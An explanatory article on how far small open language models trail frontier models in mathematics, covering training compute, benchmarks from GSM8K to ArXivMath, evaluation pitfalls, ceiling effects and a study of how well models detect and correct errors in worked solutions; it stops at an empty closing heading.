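# Small language models and mathematical reasoning: what explains the gap with frontier models

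## The models, the tests and the question

A language model is a program that continues text, and developers can train one to continue a mathematics problem with its solution. A small language model is an openly released one with up to about 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This limit is a convention that varies between authors. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time.

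In 2023 and 2024, small models trailed frontier models at almost every level of mathematics. In late 2026, the gap depends more on the test. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo et al., 2026) reports that a model with one billion parameters scored 94.01% on that year's AIME, a hard American school competition, but models of that size remain well behind on questions from current research. The possible causes usually change together, so this section first defines the terms needed to separate them.

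### Parameters, tokens and compute

Models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model processes an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage on narrower material, such as questions with good answers, and it turns a general text predictor into a model that responds to requests.

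Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that all this takes. The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model with $N$ parameters predicts one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, $4N$. Over $D$ tokens of training text the total is

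$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that gives $6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (2\times10^{12}) = 8.4\times10^{22}$ operations.

Whether a parameter count includes the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, matters more for small models than for large ones. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, whereas the later "Chinchilla" work on scaling counted every parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this mismatch. The table is a tiny share of a 70-billion-parameter model. Limite 1B has a vocabulary of 151,667 tokens with 1,280 numbers for each, so its table takes up about 194 million parameters, nearly a fifth of the model.

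### Three models

Llama-2 is a family of models that Meta released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes versions with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, though Meta held back the 34-billion one. Only the 7B and 13B versions are small. Meta trained all four on the same 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, which makes the family unusually useful for studying the effect of size, because the parameter count changes tenfold while the data stays the same. The family also allows a rough check of the compute formula $6ND$, which predicts that the 70B model should take ten times as much compute to train as the 7B model. Meta reported 1,720,320 GPU hours for the 70B model and 184,320 for the 7B, a ratio of 9.3. Meta also fine-tuned chat versions, so "Llama-2 7B" in a results table can mean either the base model or the chat model.

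Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft released in April 2024, has 3.8 billion parameters. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft pretrained it on 3.3 trillion tokens of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text (text that other language models wrote). Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.8 GB and runs on an iPhone. Microsoft also trained two larger models, phi-3-small (7 billion parameters) and phi-3-medium (14 billion), on 4.8 trillion tokens each.

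Phi-3-mini has a small parameter count, but its training compute is not small compared with Llama-2 7B's. The formula gives $7.5\times10^{22}$ operations for Phi-3-mini and $8.4\times10^{22}$ for Llama-2 7B. The totals are close because Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on far more text per parameter, about 870 tokens, compared with 286 for Llama-2 7B and 29 for Llama-2 70B. So if Phi-3-mini beats Llama-2 7B, it does so with about half the parameters but nearly the same compute.

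Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, is harder to place. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary model passes each token through one feed-forward block per layer; Mixtral has eight such blocks, the experts, in each of its 32 layers. A small router scores the eight for every token, keeps the two highest and converts their scores into weights that add up to one. The output of the layer is

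$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{8} G(x)_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ its weight, which is zero for the six experts that the router passed over. The next token may go to a different pair.

Hence there are two counts. The total covers everything the model has learned, about 47 billion parameters; the active count covers what it uses on any one token, about 13 billion. The published layer sizes show where the numbers come from. One expert has about 176 million parameters, so 8 experts in 32 layers hold about 45 billion, and the two in use per layer account for 11.3 billion. The remaining 1.6 billion or so serve every token. (The name suggests $8 \times 7 = 56$ billion, but the experts share everything outside the feed-forward blocks.)

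Mixtral counts as small only by its active parameters. It uses about 13 billion for each token, just under the 14-billion line, and that number determines how much computation each token takes. But a machine that runs Mixtral has to hold all 47 billion parameters in memory, and the model can draw on any of them over a whole solution. The count people quote tends to depend on the comparison they want to make. Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral's 13 billion active parameters with Llama-2's 70 billion, while Microsoft compared Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion with Mixtral's total, which it gave as 45 billion. Mistral has not disclosed how many tokens it trained Mixtral on, so nobody outside the company can use $6ND$ to estimate its training compute.

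### The tests, from grade school to research

GSM8K, from OpenAI, is the easiest of the common tests. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and set aside about 1,000 of them for testing. They thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. In one sample, Mrs. Lim got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 gallons yesterday evening, and 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold some at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. The task is to work out how much she earned.

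- This morning's milk: 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
- All the milk: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons.
- Milk sold: 200 − 24 = 176 gallons.
- Revenue: 176 × $3.50 = $616.

No step is hard, but a slip in any of them spoils the answer.

MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They took 12,500 problems from American school competitions, graded them from level 1 to level 5, and set aside 5,000 for testing. One problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of $x^2 + 2x = i$. They also gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Many later papers use a subset of 500 problems, MATH-500.

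AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies some of MATH's level 5 problems and is also used as a separate test. Each year has two exams of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about one time in a thousand. HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is harder still, and its February 2026 set has 33 problems. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes both formats. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that runs models on new competitions soon after they take place, reports that the top 1% of human entrants score 84.4% on AIME and 66.8% on HMMT. New problems matter because old ones are online and can end up in training data.

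By 2026 the competitions had become too easy to separate the best models, and the MathArena team retired them. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, now build a test called ArXivMath each month from newly posted research papers. Since August 2026 a language model has screened the abstracts, rejected around 95% of them, and written a question with a single exact answer from the full text of each remaining paper. A second automated pass checks, among other things, that the question does not reveal its answer, and a person reviews the remaining questions. Of the 57 questions in the August edition, 25 came from papers that had settled an open problem. One August question, which school competitions would not prepare a solver for, concerns harmonic functions on the unit ball in three dimensions. If such a function is not identically zero, on how large an area of the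 sphere can it and its gradient both vanish?

FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, aims at a similar level but keeps its problems private. It dates from late 2024 and has hundreds of original problems, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on a system of mathematical research agents, explains that professors and postdocs wrote the 50 problems of the top tier, Tier 4, as short research projects. Privacy keeps the problems out of training data but also stops outsiders from checking results. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), OpenAI financed the test and could see nearly all the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them; Epoch AI kept 50 back. The open test, ArXivMath, is probably a fair substitute for comparing models, since Dekoninck and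 colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between ArXivMath and Tier 4 scores over 28 models.

All of these tests grade only the final answer, so a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. This seems rare on easy problems. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, read 50 solutions in which a 137-billion-parameter Google model had reached the correct GSM8K answer, and found the reasoning sound in 48. Faulty reasoning behind correct answers may well be more common on research questions where a model can make an educated guess.

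### What goes into a score

A model's score depends heavily on how the evaluator writes the prompt. A few-shot prompt places a few solved examples before the question, which guide the kind of answer the model gives without changing its parameters. If the examples include worked steps, the model tends to write steps too, called a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only a final answer, but wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 when the example included the working.

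Models also pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model can get a problem right once and wrong the next time. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and evaluators estimate it by averaging several attempts. Balunovic and colleagues use four per question, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Korean model, uses eight. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is naturally higher. A third measure, maj@k, scores only the most common answer among $k$ attempts.

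Scores on small tests are noisy. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the variance of an accuracy $\hat p$ over $N$ answers as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/N$. Four attempts at each of the 30 problems in one year's AIME give 120 answers, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, and a five-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The larger problem is that laboratories use different pipelines (combinations of prompt, sampling and grading). Three reports give the following GSM8K scores for two models.

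| Model | Source of the score | Setting | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | Touvron and colleagues | 8 examples, one answer | 56.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | Jiang and colleagues | 5 examples | 53.6% |
| Llama-2 70B | Jiang and colleagues | 8 examples, majority of 8 answers | 69.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Jiang and colleagues | 5 examples | 58.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Jiang and colleagues | 8 examples, majority of 8 answers | 74.4% |
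| Mixtral 8x7B | *Phi-3 Technical Report* | 8 examples with written steps | 64.7% |

Comparing scores from different evaluation pipelines can put models in the wrong order. Mixtral leads Llama-2 by 4.8 points in both of Jiang and colleagues' settings, but Llama-2 leads by 4.9 when its best score from their paper is compared with Mixtral's score from Microsoft's.

Voting is only one reason for such swings. Microsoft's team found that putting two hash signs before the question noticeably improved Phi-3-mini's results on many tests, but left them out of its reported runs. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had to raise a standard tool's limit from 256 tokens to 1,000 because the lower limit cut some models off mid-solution. The most extreme case is Limite 1B before its fine-tuning, which Prignano and colleagues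 measured at 80.5% on GSM8K with one prompt and 46.1% after adding a marker to start the model's thinking. They suspect that their solved examples, written in the style of MATH, were a poor fit for GSM8K. Since August 2026, models have also been allowed to run code on ArXivMath, so a score there measures a model together with its software.

### Which differences could matter

When two models take the same test in the same pipeline and one scores 30 points higher, several differences between them could explain the gap. The stronger model's training text may have contained test questions or close copies of them (contamination), or the text may have been better chosen or simply larger. The model may have more parameters or more layers to process each token, or it may write longer solutions. It may have learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions or token probabilities (distillation), or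 by practising on problems with a reward for each correct final answer (reinforcement learning). The evaluator may also have let it try each question many times and then selected one of its answers.

Real pairs of models rarely differ in just one of these. Llama-2 7B and 70B come close because Meta trained them on the same text, but training the larger one took ten times the compute. Phi-3-mini and Llama-2 7B were trained with similar compute but differ in size, in the source and amount of their training text, and in fine-tuning. Limite 1B combines specialised training text with an unusually deep network, a teacher model and reinforcement learning, so its AIME score alone is not enough to determine which of them produced the result.

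Two views have framed the argument. The scale view, put most plainly by Kaplan and colleagues, is that performance depends strongly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, and only weakly on the shape of the network. The data-quality view, held by Microsoft's Phi team, is that well-chosen and synthetic text lets a small model do things previously seen only in much larger ones. These views conflict less than they appear to, because Kaplan and colleagues did not vary the quality of the data or test mathematics. They trained every model on the same collection of web text and measured how well it predicted more text.

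## How large the gap is, from 2023 to late 2026

In 2023 a typical small model failed most grade-school word problems. Meta's report on Llama-2 gave the 7-billion-parameter version 14.6% on GSM8K and 2.5% on MATH, and the 70-billion-parameter version 56.8% and 13.5%. OpenAI had already reported 92.0% on GSM8K for GPT-4, its strongest model, in March of that year. Meta's prompts included eight solved examples for GSM8K and four for MATH, while OpenAI's included five for GSM8K, but this difference is very unlikely to account for the 77-point gap on GSM8K between GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter model.

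### Small models in 2024

Within a year, small models had closed most of that gap on GSM8K. The best evidence is in the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, because Microsoft ran its own models and several rivals through the same pipeline. Microsoft gave the models eight worked examples for GSM8K and none for MATH, and prompted them to write out their steps on both. The table shows the results from spring 2024, in percent.

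| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 61.1 | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8B | 82.5 | 41.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7B | 46.4 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 7B | 59.8 | 13.6 |
| Phi-3-small | 7B | 89.6 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 8B | 77.4 | 28.2 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14B | 91.0 | 53.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B, 13B active | 64.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | undisclosed | 78.1 | 45.3 |

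Phi-3-mini scored 4.4 points higher than GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and 4.0 points lower on MATH. The two were roughly even, but GPT-3.5 was by then OpenAI's second-best model and no longer at the frontier. Phi-3-medium came within a point of the GSM8K score that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 thirteen months earlier. Size alone does not explain these scores, since the three models with about 7 billion parameters differ by up to 43 points on GSM8K.

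The MATH column is less reliable. Mixtral's 11.1% is lower than the score of Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from the same company, and Mistral AI reported 28.4% for Mixtral in its own paper, using four examples and a majority vote over four answers. Without examples in the prompt, a model can lose marks for the form of its answer as well as for its mathematics. Microsoft had also fine-tuned Phi-3-mini for chat on data that included mathematics. Phi-3-mini's 30-point lead over Mixtral on MATH is therefore probably too large, though it would likely still lead with a fairer prompt.

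Later in 2024 Microsoft compared an updated model, Phi-3.5-mini, with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model of the newer generation. Phi-3.5-mini trailed by 5 points on GSM8K (86.2% to 91.3%) and by almost 22 points on MATH, a harder test (48.5% to 70.2%). Two years later, on much harder problems, the gap is again small on the easier test and large on the harder one.

### Scores in late 2026

Prignano and colleagues made the fullest recent comparison, testing their one-billion-parameter Limite against models of many sizes. The other small models include two VibeThinker models from the Chinese company Sina Weibo and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with 753 billion parameters, has the highest score in the comparison on all four tests below. Apex Shortlist is a set of difficult olympiad-level problems that the MathArena team collected.

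All scores are percentages for a single attempt. A dagger marks scores that Prignano and colleagues copied from MathArena's leaderboard or a developer's documentation. They measured the rest themselves, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Released | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | Apex Shortlist | ArXivMath May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | Sept. 2026 | 1B | 94.0 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 25.1 |
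| VibeThinker-1.5B | Nov. 2025 | 1.5B | 70.9 | 47.3 | 10.8 | 18.1 |
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 3B | 93.9 | 79.0 | 46.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Feb. 2026 | 4B | 89.7† | 72.9† | 32.5† | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Feb. 2026 | 9B | 90.4 | 70.4 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 31B | 89.2 | 77.1 | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | Nov. 2025 | undisclosed | 91.7† | 86.4† | 66.5† | – |
| GLM 5.2 | June 2026 | 753B | 99.2† | 92.5† | 68.1† | 56.7† |
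| *Limite's deficit to GLM 5.2* | | | *5.2* | *8.9* | *17.3* | *31.6* |

The deficits in the last row compare Limite scores that Prignano and colleagues measured with GLM 5.2 scores that they copied. They used MathArena's published grader for the three competition sets, which makes those scores more comparable. On ArXivMath, they found that this grader sometimes accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, so they switched to Math-Verify. The switch may have changed Limite's score a little, but it can hardly explain the 32-point deficit, because Dekoninck and colleagues found that their parser and a language-model judge disagreed on fewer than 1% of answers.

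Copied scores can still mislead when the differences between models are small. MathArena's statistical estimate for Qwen3.5-4B on AIME is 89.7%, but *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the same model at 84.0%. That 5.7-point difference is larger than the one between Limite and GLM 5.2 on the same exam. The scores for VibeThinker-3B itself agree more closely. Its developers, Xu and colleagues, reported 94.3% over 64 attempts per problem, and Prignano and colleagues got 93.9%.

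### Ceiling effects

A test has a ceiling effect when it is too easy to separate the strongest candidates. A model that can barely solve every problem scores 100%, the same as a model that could solve far harder ones. Five points on AIME amount to one and a half problems out of 30, and a model that scores 94% can trail another by at most six points.

A formula that Dekoninck and colleagues use to estimate missing scores makes the effect easy to calculate. It comes from item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, and gives the expected score of model $m$ on question $q$ as

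$$p_{mq} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_q(\theta_m-d_q)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $d_q$ is the question's difficulty, and $\alpha_q$ describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take two imaginary models with abilities 3 and 5, and set $\alpha_q$ to 1. On questions of difficulty 0 they score 95% and 99%, which is 4 points apart. On questions of difficulty 4 they score 27% and 73%, which is 46 points apart, although neither model has changed.

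We can use the same formula to correct for the ceiling by converting each score $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two imaginary models are then 2 apart on both tests. For GLM 5.2 and Limite, the difference in log-odds is 2.1 on AIME, 0.9 on HMMT, 0.7 on Apex Shortlist and 1.4 on ArXivMath. The gap in points grows from 5 to 9 to 17 over the three competition sets, but a constant difference in ability would produce much the same growth, so it is poor evidence that Limite falls further behind as competitions get harder.

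The AIME difference of 2.1 is also unreliable. GLM 5.2's 99.2% is consistent with 119 correct answers out of 120 (four attempts at each of 30 problems), and one more mistake would have cut the difference to 1.3. The rise from 0.7 on Apex Shortlist to 1.4 on ArXivMath looks more meaningful, since neither model is close to a perfect score on either test.

Limite scores 2.3 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on AIME, but 2.7 points lower on HMMT and 15.7 points lower on Apex Shortlist. Comparing only their AIME scores would therefore lead someone to choose the wrong model for hard competition problems.

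Some near-ties hold on a harder test. Xu and colleagues also used IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards. DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, scores 94.2% on AIME 2026 against VibeThinker-3B's 94.3%, and 78.3% against 76.4% on the olympiad set. Gemini 3 Pro trails VibeThinker-3B on AIME but leads it by almost 7 points on the olympiad set. On competition problems with a checkable answer, a 3-billion-parameter model has come close to some very large models of the previous year.

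### From competitions to research

The models rank differently on research questions than on competition problems. Limite beats Qwen3.5-9B by 3.6 points on AIME, 13.3 on HMMT and 20.1 on Apex Shortlist, but trails it by 6.6 on ArXivMath, the research set. Google's Gemma 4 31B is behind Limite on all three competition sets but 10.7 points ahead on ArXivMath. ArXivMath probably requires something the competition sets don't, because the stronger model should lead on every test if the tests differed only in difficulty.

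Knowledge is a plausible explanation. A question taken from a research paper can depend on definitions and theorems that no school competition covers, and Prignano and colleagues warn that Limite may struggle with knowledge of the literature. Progress over time also fits this explanation. From VibeThinker-1.5B in November 2025 to Limite in September 2026, scores among the better very small models rose from 11% to 51% on Apex Shortlist but only from 18% to 25% on ArXivMath, where VibeThinker-3B scored 30%.

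The evidence for Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Limite is thin, however. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 40 ArXivMath questions, which would make the lead between two and three questions. Prignano and colleagues report standard errors below one point on this test, but these cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same questions. Another month's questions might shrink or remove Qwen3.5-9B's lead, though they would be very unlikely to remove GLM 5.2's lead of 32 points.

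GLM 5.2 is itself behind the frontier. Dekoninck and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5%, 91.5% and 90.4% on the August, September and October editions of ArXivMath, which they had deliberately made harder than the earlier ones. Limite's 25.1% on the May edition is at least 65 points lower. The comparison is rough, because models have been able to run code on ArXivMath since August, and Limite works only in text. Even so, Limite is probably about twice as far behind the frontier on research questions as it is behind GLM 5.2.

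FrontierMath scores have climbed just as fast. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score was 2% before OpenAI's o3, 24% after it, and 40.7% by the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts it at 94% by September 2026. Neither the Limite report nor the VibeThinker-3B report gives a FrontierMath score. A high score would be surprising, because results on ArXivMath and FrontierMath's top tier agree closely across other models.

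No comparison of small and frontier models on written proofs is available either. Prignano and colleagues chose only tests whose answers a program can check, and they say that Limite may struggle with formalisation and structured theorem proving. The nearest comparison is between large models. MathArena's ArXivLean test requires proofs of recent research results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of the September statements, GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on MathArena overall, 17.0%.

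Another MathArena test, BrokenArXiv, asks models to prove claims that recent research has refuted. A model earns full marks for pointing out that the claim is false and two thirds of the marks for saying that it has no proof, so a model that always said it had no proof would score 66.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 80% and 86% on the three latest editions. No open model of any size scored above 66.7%.

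### The lag in months

Another measure of the gap is how long ago frontier models performed as well as small models do now. Epoch AI concluded in its review of 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A longer version of the analysis, preserved on Longterm Wiki, gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for a card costing under $2,500. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

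That estimate applies only loosely to mathematics. It is based on two tests of general knowledge and science, a composite index, and a ranking by user votes. It also covers models of up to about 40 billion parameters, nearly three times the 14-billion limit.

The scores above give a rough estimate of the lag in mathematics. On GSM8K, Phi-3-medium came within a point of GPT-4 thirteen months after GPT-4's release. On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B passed Gemini 3 Pro's score seven months after Google released that model. On Apex Shortlist, Limite was still almost 16 points short of Gemini 3 Pro ten months after its release. The lag therefore depends on the test, and it is shortest on AIME, the exam with the lowest ceiling.

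Large open models are closer to the frontier than small models are, so openness alone cannot explain all of the small models' lag. Dekoninck and colleagues place Kimi K3.1 Pro four to six months behind on research mathematics. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the same model 93 days behind on a general comparison. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI.

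Public tests, such as AIME, HMMT and ArXivMath, may also overstate how well open models do. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public data and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The difference may come from leaked questions or from tuning to familiar kinds of problem.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 40% to 94% in the first nine months of 2026, so a model nine months behind the frontier that September would have scored more than 50 points lower.

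## Finding and correcting mistakes in solutions

The scores so far measure how well a model solves problems. A model used as a tutor or automatic marker must also read someone else's solution, say whether it contains a mistake, and correct the mistake if so. Small models of 2023 and 2024 were far behind GPT-4 at correcting solutions. It is less clear how far behind they were at finding mistakes, because a model can raise several of the published scores by calling almost every solution wrong.

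### The MWP-MISTAKE study

The main comparison comes from *Exposing the Achilles' Heel*, by Singh, Nambi and Vineet of Microsoft (2025). It describes MWP-MISTAKE, a set of 4,961 worked solutions to math word problems, most of them wrong. The researchers started with 535 problems, each with a correct solution, from GSM8K, the easier levels of MATH, and three other sets: SVAMP (very simple arithmetic), MATHBENCH (multiple-choice questions from middle and high school) and JEEBENCH (questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges).

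A program then made six faulty versions of each solution, each by a different rule. In one GSM8K problem, Gerald spends $100 a month on baseball supplies during a four-month season. He saves for them during the rest of the year by doing chores at $10 each, and the task is to find how many chores he must do in each of those months. The correct solution has four steps: 4 × 100 = 400, 12 − 4 = 8, 400 / 8 = 50 and 50 / 10 = 5.

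| Rule | Effect on Gerald's solution |
|---|---|
| Swap numbers around | One step now reads 8 − 8 = 4 |
| Replace numbers with random ones | One step now reads 32 / 8 = 50 |
| Swap operators | One step now reads 12 × 4 = 8 |
| Insert an unrelated step | A line about somebody called Faye, who has $30 left |
| Shuffle the steps | The $50 a month comes before the $400 |
| Delete a step | The line that works out the eight months is missing |

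These 3,210 faulty versions and the 535 correct solutions make up the rule-based set. The model-written set contains the other 1,216 solutions, all of them wrong, from Llama-2-7b-chat, Mixtral and Phi-3-mini. The researchers kept solutions that led to a wrong answer, and five volunteers checked that the reasoning contained a mistake. On Gerald's problem, Mixtral and Phi-3-mini both divided $400 by $10 and answered 40, without spreading the chores over eight months.

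In the main task, a model classifies a solution as correct or incorrect, repairs it if necessary, and gives a final answer. In one example, the problem is to find the product of the coordinates of the midpoint between (1, 1) and (−7, 5). The supplied solution miscalculates the first coordinate as (1 + (−7))/2 = 6, calculates the second as (1 + 5)/2 = 3, and multiplies them to get 18. GPT-4o classified the solution as incorrect, changed the first coordinate to −3, and gave the correct answer, −9. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the solution and answered 18.

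Singh and colleagues scored models on detection (whether the model correctly judged if a solution was right or wrong), final-answer accuracy, and rectification. The rectification score is how often a model reached the right answer after calling a solution wrong. For example, a model that flags 90 solutions as wrong and then correctly answers 45 of those problems scores 50%.

### Scores on the same solutions

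The paper's overall averages exaggerate GPT-4o's lead in detection. GPT-4o's 0.87 is an average over both sets of solutions, but Singh and colleagues scored Phi-3-mini, Mixtral and Llama-2-7b-chat only on the rule-based set, where GPT-4o scored 0.80. The table below therefore averages only the rule-based scores over the five sources.

| Model | Detection (F1) | Final answer | Rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
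| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on mathematics | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
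| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

In these results, small models trail frontier models more in correcting mistakes than in detecting them. Mixtral matched GPT-4 at detection, but its final-answer accuracy was 16 points lower. Phi-3-mini trailed GPT-4o by 17 points in detection, 30 in final-answer accuracy and 38 in rectification.

One row is probably a copying error, because the two versions of Llama-3-8B have identical final-answer scores on every source and in both sets, although their detection and rectification scores differ. More importantly, the detection and final-answer scores don't measure quite what their names suggest.

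### A checker that always says "wrong"

The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged solutions that really are wrong, with recall $R$, the share of wrong solutions that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The rule-based set has six faulty solutions for every correct one. If faulty solutions are the class to find, a checker that calls every solution wrong without reading it has a precision of 6/7 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 12/13, or about 0.92. If correct solutions are the class to find, the same checker's F1 is 0. The F1 score therefore depends on how Singh and colleagues combined the two classes, which they don't explain.

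The published GSM8K scores are almost certainly averages of two F1 scores, one for the class "wrong" and one for "correct", weighted by the number of solutions in each class. An appendix gives each model's score on each type of GSM8K solution. If these are the shares that the model judged correctly, GPT-4o flagged 86.5% of the 558 faulty solutions and accepted 69% of the 93 correct ones. Its F1 is then 0.90 for "wrong" and 0.55 for "correct", and the weighted average is 0.85, which matches its published score. The same calculation reproduces the published GSM8K scores of all twelve models.

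Under this average, the checker that labels every solution wrong scores 0.79 on the rule-based set. In the table above, only GPT-4o scores higher, by one point. On the model-written set, which has no correct solutions, the checker scores 1.00. Its overall average of 0.90 would put it first in the study, ahead of GPT-4o. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar average on a similarly lopsided set, but reports such a checker's score (0.78) for comparison.

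Another problem with the rules is that some of the faulty solutions contain no false statement. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling or deleting steps introduces no explicit error, and they describe inserted steps as distractions that are not inherently wrong. A checker that accepted every solution with shuffled or deleted steps but caught every other fault would score 0.76, less than the checker that doesn't read the solutions.

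The next table uses the appendix to separate false arithmetic from these milder changes on GSM8K, with the figures again read as shares judged correctly. "False arithmetic" covers the three rules that change numbers or operators, and "milder changes" covers the other three.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | False arithmetic flagged | Milder changes flagged | Small models' mistakes flagged |
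|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 94% | 79% | 73% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94% | 86% | 59% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 82% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 88% | 65% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 71% | 79% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 77% | 72% | 90% | 68% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83% | 72% | 61% | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 57% | 65% | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 95% | 44% | 48% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 100% | 1% | 3% | – |

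Mixtral no longer ties with GPT-4 here. GPT-4 caught more of the false arithmetic than Mixtral and raised fewer false alarms, and it lost marks mainly because it accepted solutions that were untidy but not false. Phi-3-mini missed 43% of the false arithmetic, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B have the same published GSM8K score, 0.79, but the larger model caught 17 percentage points more of the false arithmetic. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on mathematics made it flag far more of the milder changes but hardly improved its detection of false arithmetic.

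On planted arithmetic errors, the small models were further behind than the averages suggest. But on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B flagged 68% of the mistakes that small models had actually made, more than GPT-4 and nearly as many as GPT-4o, though it also rejected more correct solutions than GPT-4 did. The gap with GPT-4o was wider on the harder MATH problems, where the published F1 scores imply that Llama-3-8B flagged about 65% of the mistakes in model-written solutions and GPT-4o about 89%.

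GPT-4o ranked first, but it rejected 31% of the correct GSM8K solutions, the highest rate among the twelve models. Singh and colleagues found that it also tended to reject correct solutions on JEEBENCH, and they warn teachers not to rely on its judgement alone.

### Answers that a model can copy

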